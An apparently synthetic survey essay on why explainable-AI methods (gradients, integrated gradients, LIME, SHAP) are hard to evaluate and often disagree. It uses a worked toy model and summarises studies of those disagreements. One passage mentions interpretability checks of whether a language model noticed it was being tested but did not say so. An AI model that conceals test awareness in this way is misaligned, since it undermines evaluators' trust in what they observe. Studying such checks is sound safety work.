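# Why Explainable AI Methods Are Hard to Evaluate: Human Judgement, Generalisation, Causality and Disagreement

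## Explanation methods and the ways they are evaluated

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning research that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. Most of the models it studies are black boxes. For instance, a hospital's image classifier takes in the brightness of every pixel in a scan and returns a probability of disease. A training procedure, rather than a person, found the rule for doing this by adjusting parameters, often millions of them, until the model's outputs fitted a large set of past examples. Anyone with access can run the model as often as they like, but reading its parameters one by one doesn't explain why a particular scan got a high score.

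One response is to use only models that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree. Post hoc explanation instead leaves the trained model unchanged and adds a second procedure, called an explainer, to explain the model's prediction for a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model that predicts flu for a patient. Their explainer lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, and a doctor can then decide whether to trust the result. Such a list is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a signed score for its contribution to the prediction.

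"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a case in which explanations revealed a problem that the accuracy figure did not. A text classifier trained to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism got 94% of unseen posts right, but the explanations attributed its predictions to words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

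### How the main explainers compute their scores

The differences between explainers are easy to see in a model small enough to work by hand. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2^2$, and let the input be $(2, 2)$. The output is $6 + 4 = 10$, and each explainer has to score the two features.

The oldest of the common answers is the plain gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

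Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the gradient to image classifiers. They took the absolute value of the slope at each pixel and drew the result as a "saliency map". A small change to a bright pixel on the map moves the class score a lot. The method takes little compute, since one backward pass through the network yields every slope. For the toy model the slopes are $3$ and $2x_2 = 4$, so the gradient gives $(3, 4)$.

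Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's own value, $\phi_i = x_i \cdot \partial f(x) / \partial x_i$, which gives $(6, 8)$. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, trace it to earlier researchers who wanted sharper maps, and argue that the multiplication changes which question the method answers. Their example is a linear model of the capital two investments will produce, $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should look at the slopes, which favour the second investment about ten to one. But if the investor has already put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first accounts for \$105,000 of the final capital and the second for only \$10,000. Gradient times input therefore ranks the first investment higher, which is correct when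 the question is how much each one contributes to the total.

In a linear model these shares add up to the output, but in the toy model they add up to 14 while the output is 10. The squared term causes the difference. Its slope is 4 at $x_2 = 2$ but smaller between 0 and 2, so multiplying the final slope by the whole distance overstates the contribution of $x_2$. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a more extreme example, a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, so the function's only feature gets a share of zero, even after multiplying by the input.

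Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input with which to compare the real one. For images they suggest an all-black picture. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, put the reason for a baseline simply: asking how far a feature is responsible for an output makes sense only once somebody has specified what the input should be instead. The explainer then moves in a straight line from baseline to input, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature travelled:

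$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 s_i\bigl(x' + t\,(x - x')\bigr)\, dt$$

Here $s_i$ is the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$ at a given point, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. The scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In the toy model with baseline $(0, 0)$, the slope for $x_1$ is 3 everywhere, so its score is $2 \times 3 = 6$. The slope for $x_2$ rises steadily from 0 to 4 and averages 2, so its score is $2 \times 2 = 4$. The scores $(6, 4)$ sum to 10.

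LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the explainer that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, uses no slopes at all and works on any model that accepts queries. It first cuts the input into parts a person would recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It makes many altered copies by switching random parts off, which means deleting the words or greying out the patches, and runs the model on every copy. Then it fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results by minimising

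$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ records which parts are present in it, $D$ measures distance from the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. The user also limits how many parts $g$ may use, and the coefficients of $g$ are the explanation.

If "off" means "set to zero", the toy model has only four possible copies, with outputs 0, 6, 4 and 10. The linear function $6z_1' + 4z_2'$ matches all four, so LIME also gives $(6, 4)$, however the copies are weighted. A linear function rarely fits a real model this exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues note that when a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. A list of present and absent patches also cannot convey some kinds of behaviour, such as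 a model labelling sepia-toned photographs "retro".

The last approach comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had worked out in 1953 how to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated features as the players and called the resulting scores SHAP values. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when it has only the features in the set $S$, and let $d$ be the number of features. Then

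$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The formula gives the average change in the output when feature $i$ is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. If a missing feature counts as zero, the toy model's output goes 0, 6, 10 when $x_1$ is added first and 0, 4, 10 when $x_2$ is added first. In both orders, $x_1$ adds 6 and $x_2$ adds 4.

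The Shapley calculation matches integrated gradients in this example because the features contribute separately. For $x_1 x_2^2$ at the same input, integrated gradients from zero gives $(8/3, 16/3)$, while the Shapley calculation gives $(4, 4)$.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: they sum to the output when added to a constant for the starting point, they give nothing to missing features, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to rely more on that feature. The theorem assumes that $v$ is already defined, but most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP averages the model's output over values the missing features might have taken. Sarpong and Commey (2026) say in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that how to do this averaging is often the most consequential choice in the calculation. Exact calculation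 generally becomes infeasible beyond about 20 features, because $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets. Kernel SHAP instead estimates the values from a sample of subsets, using a regression like LIME's with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived for the purpose.

| Explainer | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Sum | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 4 | 7 | $x_2$ |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 8 | 14 | $x_2$ |
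| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 6 | 4 | 10 | $x_1$ |
| LIME, "off" = 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 | $x_1$ |
| Shapley value, missing = 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 | $x_1$ |

The arithmetic in this table is correct, but the answer to which feature mattered more depends on the row. Such conflicts also occur with real models, and *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) starts from the resulting difficulty of choosing an explanation.

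### Why there is no answer key

In principle, it is easy to check a classifier's prediction, such as "zebra", against the photograph's label in the dataset, but datasets have no such labels for explanations.

People could draw a box around the animal in an image as a reference and measure how much of the attribution falls inside it. Sundararajan and colleagues considered this test but noted that the surroundings may really have influenced the network. In their photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlighted pixels on the leaf. Counting those pixels as an error would assume that the network uses the same evidence as a person.

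*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth": the features that determine the label in the world, and the features that influence the model's output, whether or not they are sensible. In the newsgroup case, the word "Posting" influences the model's output but does not determine the label. An explainer has to identify the features that influence the model, but nobody has a list of these for a real network. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) points out that writing one would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which the explainer was supposed to provide. Researchers can avoid this problem by using artificial data and models that they control, but they are then studying artificial data and models rather than real ones.

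Even full knowledge of a model may not be enough to determine which explanation of it is correct. The toy model's formula describes it completely but does not settle whether $(3, 4)$ or $(6, 4)$ is the correct explanation. Somebody first has to decide whether the question is about small changes to the input or about dividing up the output relative to zero. Better tools for looking inside networks might eventually supply the missing facts about a model, but somebody would still have to choose the question.

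Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish three sources of a bad result: a misbehaving model, a misbehaving explainer, and artefacts from altering the data. They therefore argued from axioms, properties such as completeness that any good explainer ought to have. Axioms rule out some methods, but those that remain can still produce different explanations. For example, integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy completeness but give different attributions for $x_1 x_2^2$.

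The same gap exists for the newest language models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) discusses the system cards (technical reports that accompany a release) for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5. In these, Anthropic used interpretability tools to investigate questions such as whether a model had noticed it was being tested but had not said so. These questions have no known answers to check the tools against, and most of the examples come with caveats about how far to trust them. The paper proposes grading tools on substitute questions that have the same form but can be answered by experiment, though it accepts that a good grade on those is not useful in itself.

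### Faithfulness and plausibility

Without a known correct explanation to compare against, the natural test is whether an explanation makes sense. This measures plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines as how convincing an interpretation is to humans. Faithfulness, which other papers call fidelity or correctness, is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does.

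An explanation can be convincing even when it misdescribes the model. A doctor might read that sneezing and headache led to a flu prediction and find this convincing. If the same prediction had come from a model that uses only the patient's ID number, the explanation would be just as convincing but false. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a real dataset in which patient ID was strongly correlated with the outcome to be predicted.

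*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes a version of this swap for real networks. The experimenters replace a trained network's weights with random ones, either all together or layer by layer, then run the explainer again and compare the maps. If the explainer depends on what the network learned, the map should change. Guided backpropagation uses a modified gradient that suppresses some of the signals passing back through the network. Sarpong and Commey recount that its maps looked much the same with random weights, which nobody could have known from the original maps alone.

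An accurate explanation can also look wrong. "Posting" is an absurd reason for classing a text as atheist, but the classifier did use it, and a reader who marked LIME down for reporting it would have blamed the explainer for the classifier's fault. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a reasonable-looking heatmap can mean that the model and the explainer both worked or that both failed, while a strange-looking one can mean that either of them failed. Judging by appearance leads to the right conclusion only when both worked.

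Ancona and colleagues expect the errors to be systematic, because people will favour explainers whose output is close to their own expectations over those that track the network more closely. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may therefore be the worst case, since legal consequences can depend on whether the explanation is true. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. Evaluations still can't ignore human appeal entirely, because even a perfectly faithful explanation is no use if nobody can follow it.

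### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers judged interpretability by a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They sorted other evaluation methods by who takes part and what the participants do, and most later work uses their scheme.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explainer by having experts use it on the real task. If an explainer is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors make diagnoses with it, and the experimenter checks whether they catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how much explanations written by other humans would have helped. Application-grounded evaluation gives the most direct evidence that an explanation is useful, but it takes a lot of time and effort.

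Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. Participants may see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they get an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a counterfactual variant, they identify what would have to change in the input for the model to answer differently. Picking the better explanation tests plausibility, while forward simulation tests whether people have learned something about the model.

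*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a recent study in which people picked their favourite explanations. For a master's thesis, Zofia Frackowiak showed students and research staff photographs of well-known animals, each with up to six explanations of a network's prediction, and hid the names of the explainers. Respondents could choose up to two explanations. Across 148 completed surveys, ProtoPNet collected 1,045 points, ACE 763 and RISE 643. The survey also asked which parts of each animal ought to matter. For some animals, respondents' choices of explanation correlated strongly with their answers, such as stripes for zebras and the trunk for elephants. This is roughly the bias Ancona and colleagues had predicted, and it makes the point totals hard to interpret as evidence about the network.

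Functionally-grounded evaluation, which can be called a "computed test", scores explanations with a formula and has no human participants. One simple test counts the features an explanation uses and gives better scores to shorter lists. Another removes the pixels that the explanation scored highest and measures how far the model's output falls. Such tests are fast, cheap and repeatable, and Stefanowski writes that they now dominate the XAI literature. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought them most appropriate once experiments with people had confirmed that the formula reflects something people need.

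A computed test can also favour an explainer that is defined to pass it. One such test checks whether the scores sum to the change in output. Gradient times input would fail it on the toy model, where its scores sum to 14 but the output changes by 10. Integrated gradients will pass on any suitably smooth model because its definition guarantees the sum, so passing is no evidence that it splits the change correctly between the features.

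### Catalogues of qualities and metrics

Two large reviews have tried to list what these evaluations measure. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) covers 606 papers published at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 312 introduced a new explanation method, and one in three of those offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked right.

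They break the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, the "Co-12". Some concern its content:

- correctness, which is faithfulness under another name
- completeness, or how much of the model's behaviour it covers
- consistency, so that identical inputs get identical explanations
- continuity, so that similar inputs get similar ones
- contrastivity, or how well it separates this outcome from other possible outcomes
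- covariate complexity, or how hard the features in it are to understand

The other six properties concern an explanation's presentation and its users. They are compactness (size), composition (format), confidence (whether the explanation indicates uncertainty), context (relevance to the user's needs), coherence (fit with what people already believe) and controllability (whether the user can interact with the explanation). Coherence is close to plausibility, and because it is listed separately from correctness, an explanation can score well on coherence and badly on correctness.

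Dembinsky and colleagues covered only computed tests. They gathered over 360 individual metrics from 362 publications and merged them into 41 groups, where earlier reviews had reported between 10 and 90. They sort the groups under seven qualities instead of twelve: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. The two lists overlap a good deal but share few names, so a reader comparing papers has to check whether one paper's "fidelity" is another's "correctness".

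An explanation can score well on a metric and still be wrong. Stefanowski cites experiments by Riccardo Guidotti on the danger of relying on high fidelity alone. In these experiments, feature-importance explainers failed to identify all the relevant features or weight them correctly, and rule-based explainers missed some of the conditions in the true rules as the number of features grew.

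## How often explanation methods disagree about the same prediction

On a real model, explainers can disagree about whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, as well as about the order of the features. Rawal and colleagues ran four explainers on a single prediction from a neural network that detects diabetes. SHAP gave the patient's body mass index a negative score, which makes it evidence against diabetes, while integrated gradients gave it a positive score and placed it among the important features. A doctor's conclusion about how the patient's weight affected the model's estimate would therefore depend on which of these two explanations they saw.

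*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name "disagreement problem" for cases where different explainers give conflicting explanations of the same prediction by the same model. This definition excludes conflicts between explanations of different models. For example, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to different models that make the same predictions. Two such models can reach the same output in different ways, so two different explanations may both be correct. When explainers disagree about one model's prediction for one input, differences between models cannot be the reason.

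### What data scientists count as a conflict

Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists who use explainers at work, for half an hour each, from three American companies in technology and financial services. Twenty-two said they almost always ran more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) said they had often run into some form of disagreement. The researchers recruited them by emailing the companies' explainable machine learning groups, so the 84% describes people with unusual exposure to the problem. It is also a share of people, not predictions, so it doesn't measure how often two explainers conflict.

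The interviews are more useful for understanding what people mean by "disagree". Twenty-one interviewees looked at which features ranked highest, typically the top five to ten. Nineteen looked at the sign of each score. One recalled a loan denial where the first explanation counted bankruptcy towards the denial and the second counted it against. Eighteen looked at the order of the top features, and 16 at the relative order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score.

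Twenty-four of the 25 (96%) held that raw scores from different explainers are not directly comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP returns shares of the output. By this standard, the gradient and integrated gradients conflict in the toy model because the gradient ranks $x_2$ first and integrated gradients ranks $x_1$ first, not because they give $x_1$ different scores (3 and 6).

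### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Let $T_k(E)$ be the set of $k$ features with the largest scores in explanation $E$, ignoring signs. The simplest measure, feature agreement, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{FeatureAgreement}(E_a, E_b, k) = \frac{|T_k(E_a) \cap T_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Three stricter measures also divide by $k$ but count a shared feature only if its rank, its sign, or both match. The remaining two do not use $k$ and work on any set of features the user picks. The table applies all six to the toy model, where the gradient gives $(3, 4)$ and integrated gradients gives $(6, 4)$.

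| Measure | What it measures | Top feature ($k=1$) | Both features ($k=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top-$k$ sets | 0 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Shared features with the same rank | 0 | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Shared features with the same sign | 0 | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared features with the same rank and sign | 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | – | −1 |
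| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | – | 0 |

With $k=1$, the two top sets have no features in common. With $k=2$, feature agreement must be 1, because the model has only two features and each set contains both. Rank agreement is still 0, since neither feature holds the same rank in both explanations. A reader who saw only feature agreement at $k=2$ would think the two explainers agreed perfectly, even though the rank correlation for the same scores has its lowest possible value.

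Two random rankings of seven features share on average 5/7 of their top five, a feature agreement of 0.71. Their rank agreement averages only 1/7, or 0.14, their pairwise rank agreement averages 0.5, and their rank correlation averages 0. Krishna and colleagues call disagreement non-trivial when the rank correlation is below 0.5 or any other measure is below 0.75. On seven features, a score of 0.75 is therefore barely better than chance for feature agreement but would be a very good match for rank agreement.

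### What the experiment found

Krishna and colleagues tested six explainers on four datasets. The final version of their paper, published in 2024, lists six kinds of model, while the preprint lists eight. Two datasets are tables. COMPAS describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, and the models predict whether a commercial algorithm rated each defendant a high or low risk for reoffending. German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two tree-based models on each table. For text, they trained an LSTM, an older type of language network, to sort news sentences by topic. For photographs, they used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier.

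The experimenters compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input. Several of these methods depend on the number of random samples or steps used. The experimenters raised that number until the explanations stopped changing much, or set it well above the recommended level, so using too few samples or steps should account for little of the disagreement they found.

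The six explainers form 15 pairs, and for the neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of these had a negative rank correlation on at least some individual defendants, though not necessarily on average. In those cases, features near the top of one explanation tended to be near the bottom of the other. Feature agreement suggests much less disagreement. In its summary of the results, *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2024) reports 79% to 100% agreement for the top five features, though random rankings would already reach 71%.

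The plain gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly with each other, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients, but pairs that mixed the two groups agreed much less. Disagreement on German Credit was similar and sometimes stronger. It was also at least as strong for the neural networks as for logistic regression, which led Krishna and colleagues to suggest that explainers may disagree more as models become more complex. They saw no drastic change overall when they added two datasets with up to 128 features, although LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed less with the other explainers on the largest one.

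On news text, the experimenters compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical sentence. Rank agreement, the share of these words that two explainers put in the same position, was below 0.1 for most pairs. Random rankings of a 44-word sentence would average about 0.02, so most pairs did a little better than chance. Explainers agreed more often on which words were in the top 11, regardless of order. The plain gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top 11, compared with 25% expected by chance.

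### Regions and pixels

On photographs, some explainers agreed closely while others showed almost no agreement. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole regions, taken from existing maps that divide each photograph into its objects and background. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.90, and they shared 95% of their top regions. The gradient-based explainers scored individual pixels. The rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, about what two unrelated rankings would give.

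Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement could depend on how finely an explanation divides the image. This is plausible because a photograph has a handful of regions but tens of thousands of pixels. Two explanations could both put much of their weight on a dog in the photograph but rank the pixels inside it in quite different orders. A person would probably say that the two explanations agreed.

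However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unit, because the explainers changed too. LIME and Kernel SHAP both rely on a linear regression. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are less alike, and they also disagreed on COMPAS, which has no pixels. But LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed better on photographs than on tables or text, so their similarity can't fully explain their high agreement there. A cleaner test would sum each gradient-based explainer's pixel scores within each region and correlate the totals. Without that test, neither 0.90 nor 0.001 can be taken as the general level of agreement on images.

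### How practitioners chose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study to find out what people do when explanations conflict. It had 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Twelve of the 25 had already taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for predictions about COMPAS defendants.

In 68% of the answers, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This doesn't show how common disagreement is, because the researchers picked the cases, and it isn't clear how. According to the main text, they looked for strong disagreement, but according to an appendix, they chose the defendant with the highest rank correlation for each pair, which would have selected for agreement.

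Participants who saw a conflict then said which explanation they would rely on. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". Kernel SHAP was the favourite, chosen 67% of the time when it was one of two conflicting explanations, against 7% for gradient times input. The reasons fell into a few groups:

- 33% cited the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent its paper was.
- 32% said that one explanation fitted their intuition better.
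- 23% said that LIME and SHAP are the right tools for tabular data.

Only the second group used the explanations they were shown, and they judged them by how plausible they seemed. One participant relied on Kernel SHAP because it matched their guess about which features were relevant, but admitted that the guess might be wrong. Participants who gave the other two reasons would have made the same choice whatever the explanations contained.

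The researchers also asked what participants did in their own work. Nineteen people who had used explainers answered, and 14 said they ran into disagreements. Seven of the 14 resolved them by personal rules, such as picking a favourite method or one with well-documented software. Five had no method, and some of these hoped that researchers would supply one. The other two said they would try to measure faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of respondents used ad hoc heuristics or were unsure what to do, which is the first two groups combined, or 12 of the 14 people. This sample is enough to show that experienced users can lack a principled way to choose, but it is far too small to estimate how many do.

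### Other explainers, other models

Krishna and colleagues named the problem but were not the first to measure it. Brughmans and colleagues credit Neely and colleagues (2021) with the first measurement. Neely and colleagues compared six kinds of explanation on text classifiers and found average rank correlations between 0.19 and 0.27, depending on the dataset. In 2022, Roy and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP on a model that predicts software defects. The two methods disagreed more about the ranking of the important features than about which features were important or what signs they had.

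The models in the Krishna experiment are all old now, and none was a transformer, the design behind current language models. Later work on tabular data has mostly found a similar spread in agreement. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on California housing data and measured pairwise rank agreement, the share of feature pairs that two explanation methods put in the same order. Agreement was 87% between the plain gradient and integrated gradients, but only 56% between SmoothGrad and LIME, where random ordering would give 50%.

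The largest measurement of disagreement covers counterfactual explanations, which name changes to the input that would have changed the model's decision, such as a higher income for a rejected loan applicant. These explanations don't rank or score the features, so most of the six measures don't apply. Brughmans and colleagues ran ten counterfactual algorithms, together with SHAP and a rule-based explainer called Anchors, on two models for each of 40 tabular datasets, producing 192,000 explanations.

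One example is a 26-year-old widow whom the model predicted to earn less than \$50,000 a year. Two versions of an algorithm called NICE changed the prediction by raising only her capital gains, to \$8,614. Another algorithm, SEDC, changed her sex, age, marital status and education, among other things. A third, CBR, found no counterfactual. A company that didn't want to reveal that its model responds to sex could choose NICE over SEDC.

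Brughmans and colleagues worried mainly that somebody could hide a given feature by choosing which explanation to show, so they counted the share of features that at least one explanation leaves out. For the random forest models, the average was 99.6% across the ten counterfactual algorithms and 97% across the four that aim only to keep the changes small. Counterfactual explanations are short, so they leave out most features whether or not they agree. If all ten algorithms changed the same single feature in a dataset of 14, the measure would still be 93%. It is therefore a good measure of how easily somebody could hide a feature, but a poor measure of how far the algorithms conflict.

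Different counterfactuals may not really conflict, since each successful one correctly identifies changes that would flip the prediction. The widow's two explanations can both be true, whereas it is harder to see how her body mass index could count both for and against a diagnosis. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) adds that a choice of counterfactuals can be beneficial when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it want the same thing. For example, a rejected applicant may find one set of changes achievable and another impossible.

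More recent work has found the same variety but has not repeated the count on that scale. Stefanowski reports that even very similar algorithms produce significantly different counterfactuals. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) attributes the variety to each method defining a "minimal" change differently, and notes that a single method can return several different explanations of the same decision.

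The recent evidence for language models is more limited. *DMDIntel* (2026) proposes a new explainer and compares it with SHAP, integrated gradients and a method based on principal component analysis, using two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. SHAP and integrated gradients gave short lists of important tokens (words or pieces of words), while the other two methods gave longer ones. The comparison also serves to promote the paper's own explainer. It covers only two sentences, one expressing negative sentiment and one containing hate speech, so it shows that the methods can disagree but not how often they do.

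In text generation, it is less clear what counts as "the same prediction". A classifier produces one output for each input, but a language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones as well as the prompt. In an example from *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026), a model has written "Le chien est" and the next token is "noir". An explanation of that step should give some credit to the first three words, because they help determine the next token. Which parts of the original prompt led to "noir" is a different question. The paper shows that the same attribution method produces different maps for different questions like these, and criticises explainers for language models for often leaving the question unstated. Two maps could therefore conflict even if they came from the same method.

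### Whether the measured disagreement is trivial

Much of this disagreement may be trivial. If two features have scores of 0.31 and 0.30, a tiny difference between explainers can swap their ranks, and that lowers rank agreement as much as swapping the most and least important features would.

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) make this objection with a made-up example in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*. Two explainers score the words of "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". Both score "great" highest, at 1.00 and 0.80. The other six words all score between 0.01 and 0.06, but the two explainers rank them in opposite orders. Kendall's correlation, which compares how many pairs of words are in the same order with how many are in the opposite order, is −0.43. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is 0.99. Pearson's is the more sensible measure here, since the explanations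 agree on the only word with a high score.

The objection also applies to some of Krishna and colleagues' measures. They tried a softer version of rank agreement that gives partial credit when a feature's two ranks are close. It would raise the agreement score on the toy model from 0 to 0.5. It also produced higher agreement on COMPAS, and they describe disagreement under their softer measures as "slightly lower" overall.

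Jukić and colleagues then tested real classifiers, and their results only partly support the objection. For an LSTM-based model on movie reviews, explanations from integrated gradients and the closely related Grad-SHAP had a Kendall correlation of 0.68 but a Pearson correlation of 0.94, which indicates hardly any disagreement. For DistilBERT, a small transformer, however, explanations from integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network, had Kendall correlations between 0.10 and 0.13 on the four datasets. The Pearson correlations were higher, between 0.20 and 0.27, but still low.

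Even that rise overstates the role of near-ties, because the two correlations are on different scales. For normally distributed scores, a Pearson correlation of 0.27 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.17, even without near-ties. Pearson's correlation can also be the lower of the two. Schwarzschild and colleagues, who rank features by the size of each score and ignore its sign, give an example of two explanations that rank the features identically but have a Pearson correlation of −0.83.

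Some disagreement between methods may arise because a single method can give different explanations for the same prediction each time it runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tests how much SHAP and LIME explanations change when a numerical feature's exact values are replaced with a few broad bins while the prediction model stays fixed. With five or more bins, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between two runs on the same input. Any comparison of LIME with another explainer therefore also needs a measure of how much LIME varies between runs. Krishna and colleagues partly address this by checking that more samples made little difference, but many users run LIME once with its default settings.

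Near-ties and random noise probably explain many of the lowest rank agreement scores, especially on text, where many words have importance scores close to zero. They don't explain well why methods give an important feature opposite signs, as in the diabetes case, or why DistilBERT's Pearson correlations are low.

Two explainers can disagree about a prediction and both be faithful. Jukić and colleagues argue that at least one must be unfaithful, because a trained model can have only one ranking of features behind a given decision. The toy model is a counterexample, since it has two correct rankings that answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey treat disagreement as informative only when the explainers meet certain conditions, including sharing a baseline and altering the input in the same way. The plain gradient and Kernel SHAP don't meet these conditions. They compute different quantities,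 and Sarpong and Commey think it would be strange if they agreed.

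## Why explanation methods disagree

The toy model's two rankings are both correct because they describe different changes. The gradient, $(3, 4)$, describes a small step away from the input. Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 adds 0.03 to the output, and raising $x_2$ by 0.01 adds about 0.04. Integrated gradients, $(6, 4)$, describes the whole move from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 2)$. It attributes 6 of the output's 10-unit increase to $x_1$ and 4 to $x_2$.

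Many disagreements on real models are probably of this kind. Others come from random sampling inside the explainer, and a few from explainers whose scores barely depend on the model.

### How the baseline changes the answer

A single explainer can also give conflicting scores for one prediction. With the same toy model and input, moving the baseline of integrated gradients from $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 0)$ changes the output at the baseline to 9, which leaves only 1 unit to divide between the features. The slope for $x_1$ is still 3 everywhere, but $x_1$ now goes down from 3 to 2, so its score is $(2 - 3) \times 3 = -3$. The score for $x_2$ stays at 4. The attribution is now $(-3, 4)$, so the feature with the largest score under the old baseline has a negative score under the new one.

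The method is working correctly, because reducing $x_1$ from 3 to 2 lowers the output. A baseline of $(2, 0)$ gives $x_1$ a score of zero because the input and baseline have the same value of $x_1$, even though each extra unit of $x_1$ would add 3 to the output. The gradient is the same in all three cases, since it doesn't use a baseline.

Sarpong and Commey list the baselines in common use: all zeros, the average of the data, examples drawn from the training set, and baselines designed for one kind of data, such as a blurred copy of a photograph. Zero is often an odd choice for tabular data about people. No patient has a body mass index of zero, so if a model's diabetes estimate rises with body mass index, a comparison with zero gives every patient a positive score for it. SHAP usually compares the patient with other people in the data, so patients with a below-average body mass index would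 tend to get a negative score. This difference in baselines could produce the conflict that Rawal and colleagues found, where SHAP and integrated gradients gave a patient's body mass index opposite signs.

Two explainers can use the same baseline and still give different attributions. For $x_1 x_2^2$ at $(2, 2)$, integrated gradients and the Shapley calculation both start from zero and divide the output of 8 between the features, but they follow different paths to the input. Integrated gradients raises the two features together and gives $(8/3, 16/3)$. The Shapley calculation raises one feature all the way and then the other. The product stays at zero until both features are nonzero, so the feature raised second gets all 8 units, and averaging over the two orders gives $(4, 4)$.

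Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to five choices that users rarely see: the baseline, the path, what it means for a feature to be absent, how an explainer generates altered copies of the input, and, for methods that pass scores backwards through a network, the rule for sharing a score among neurons. Defining absence includes choosing between conditional and interventional Shapley values, and therefore between causal questions.

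### Eight explainers as simple approximations

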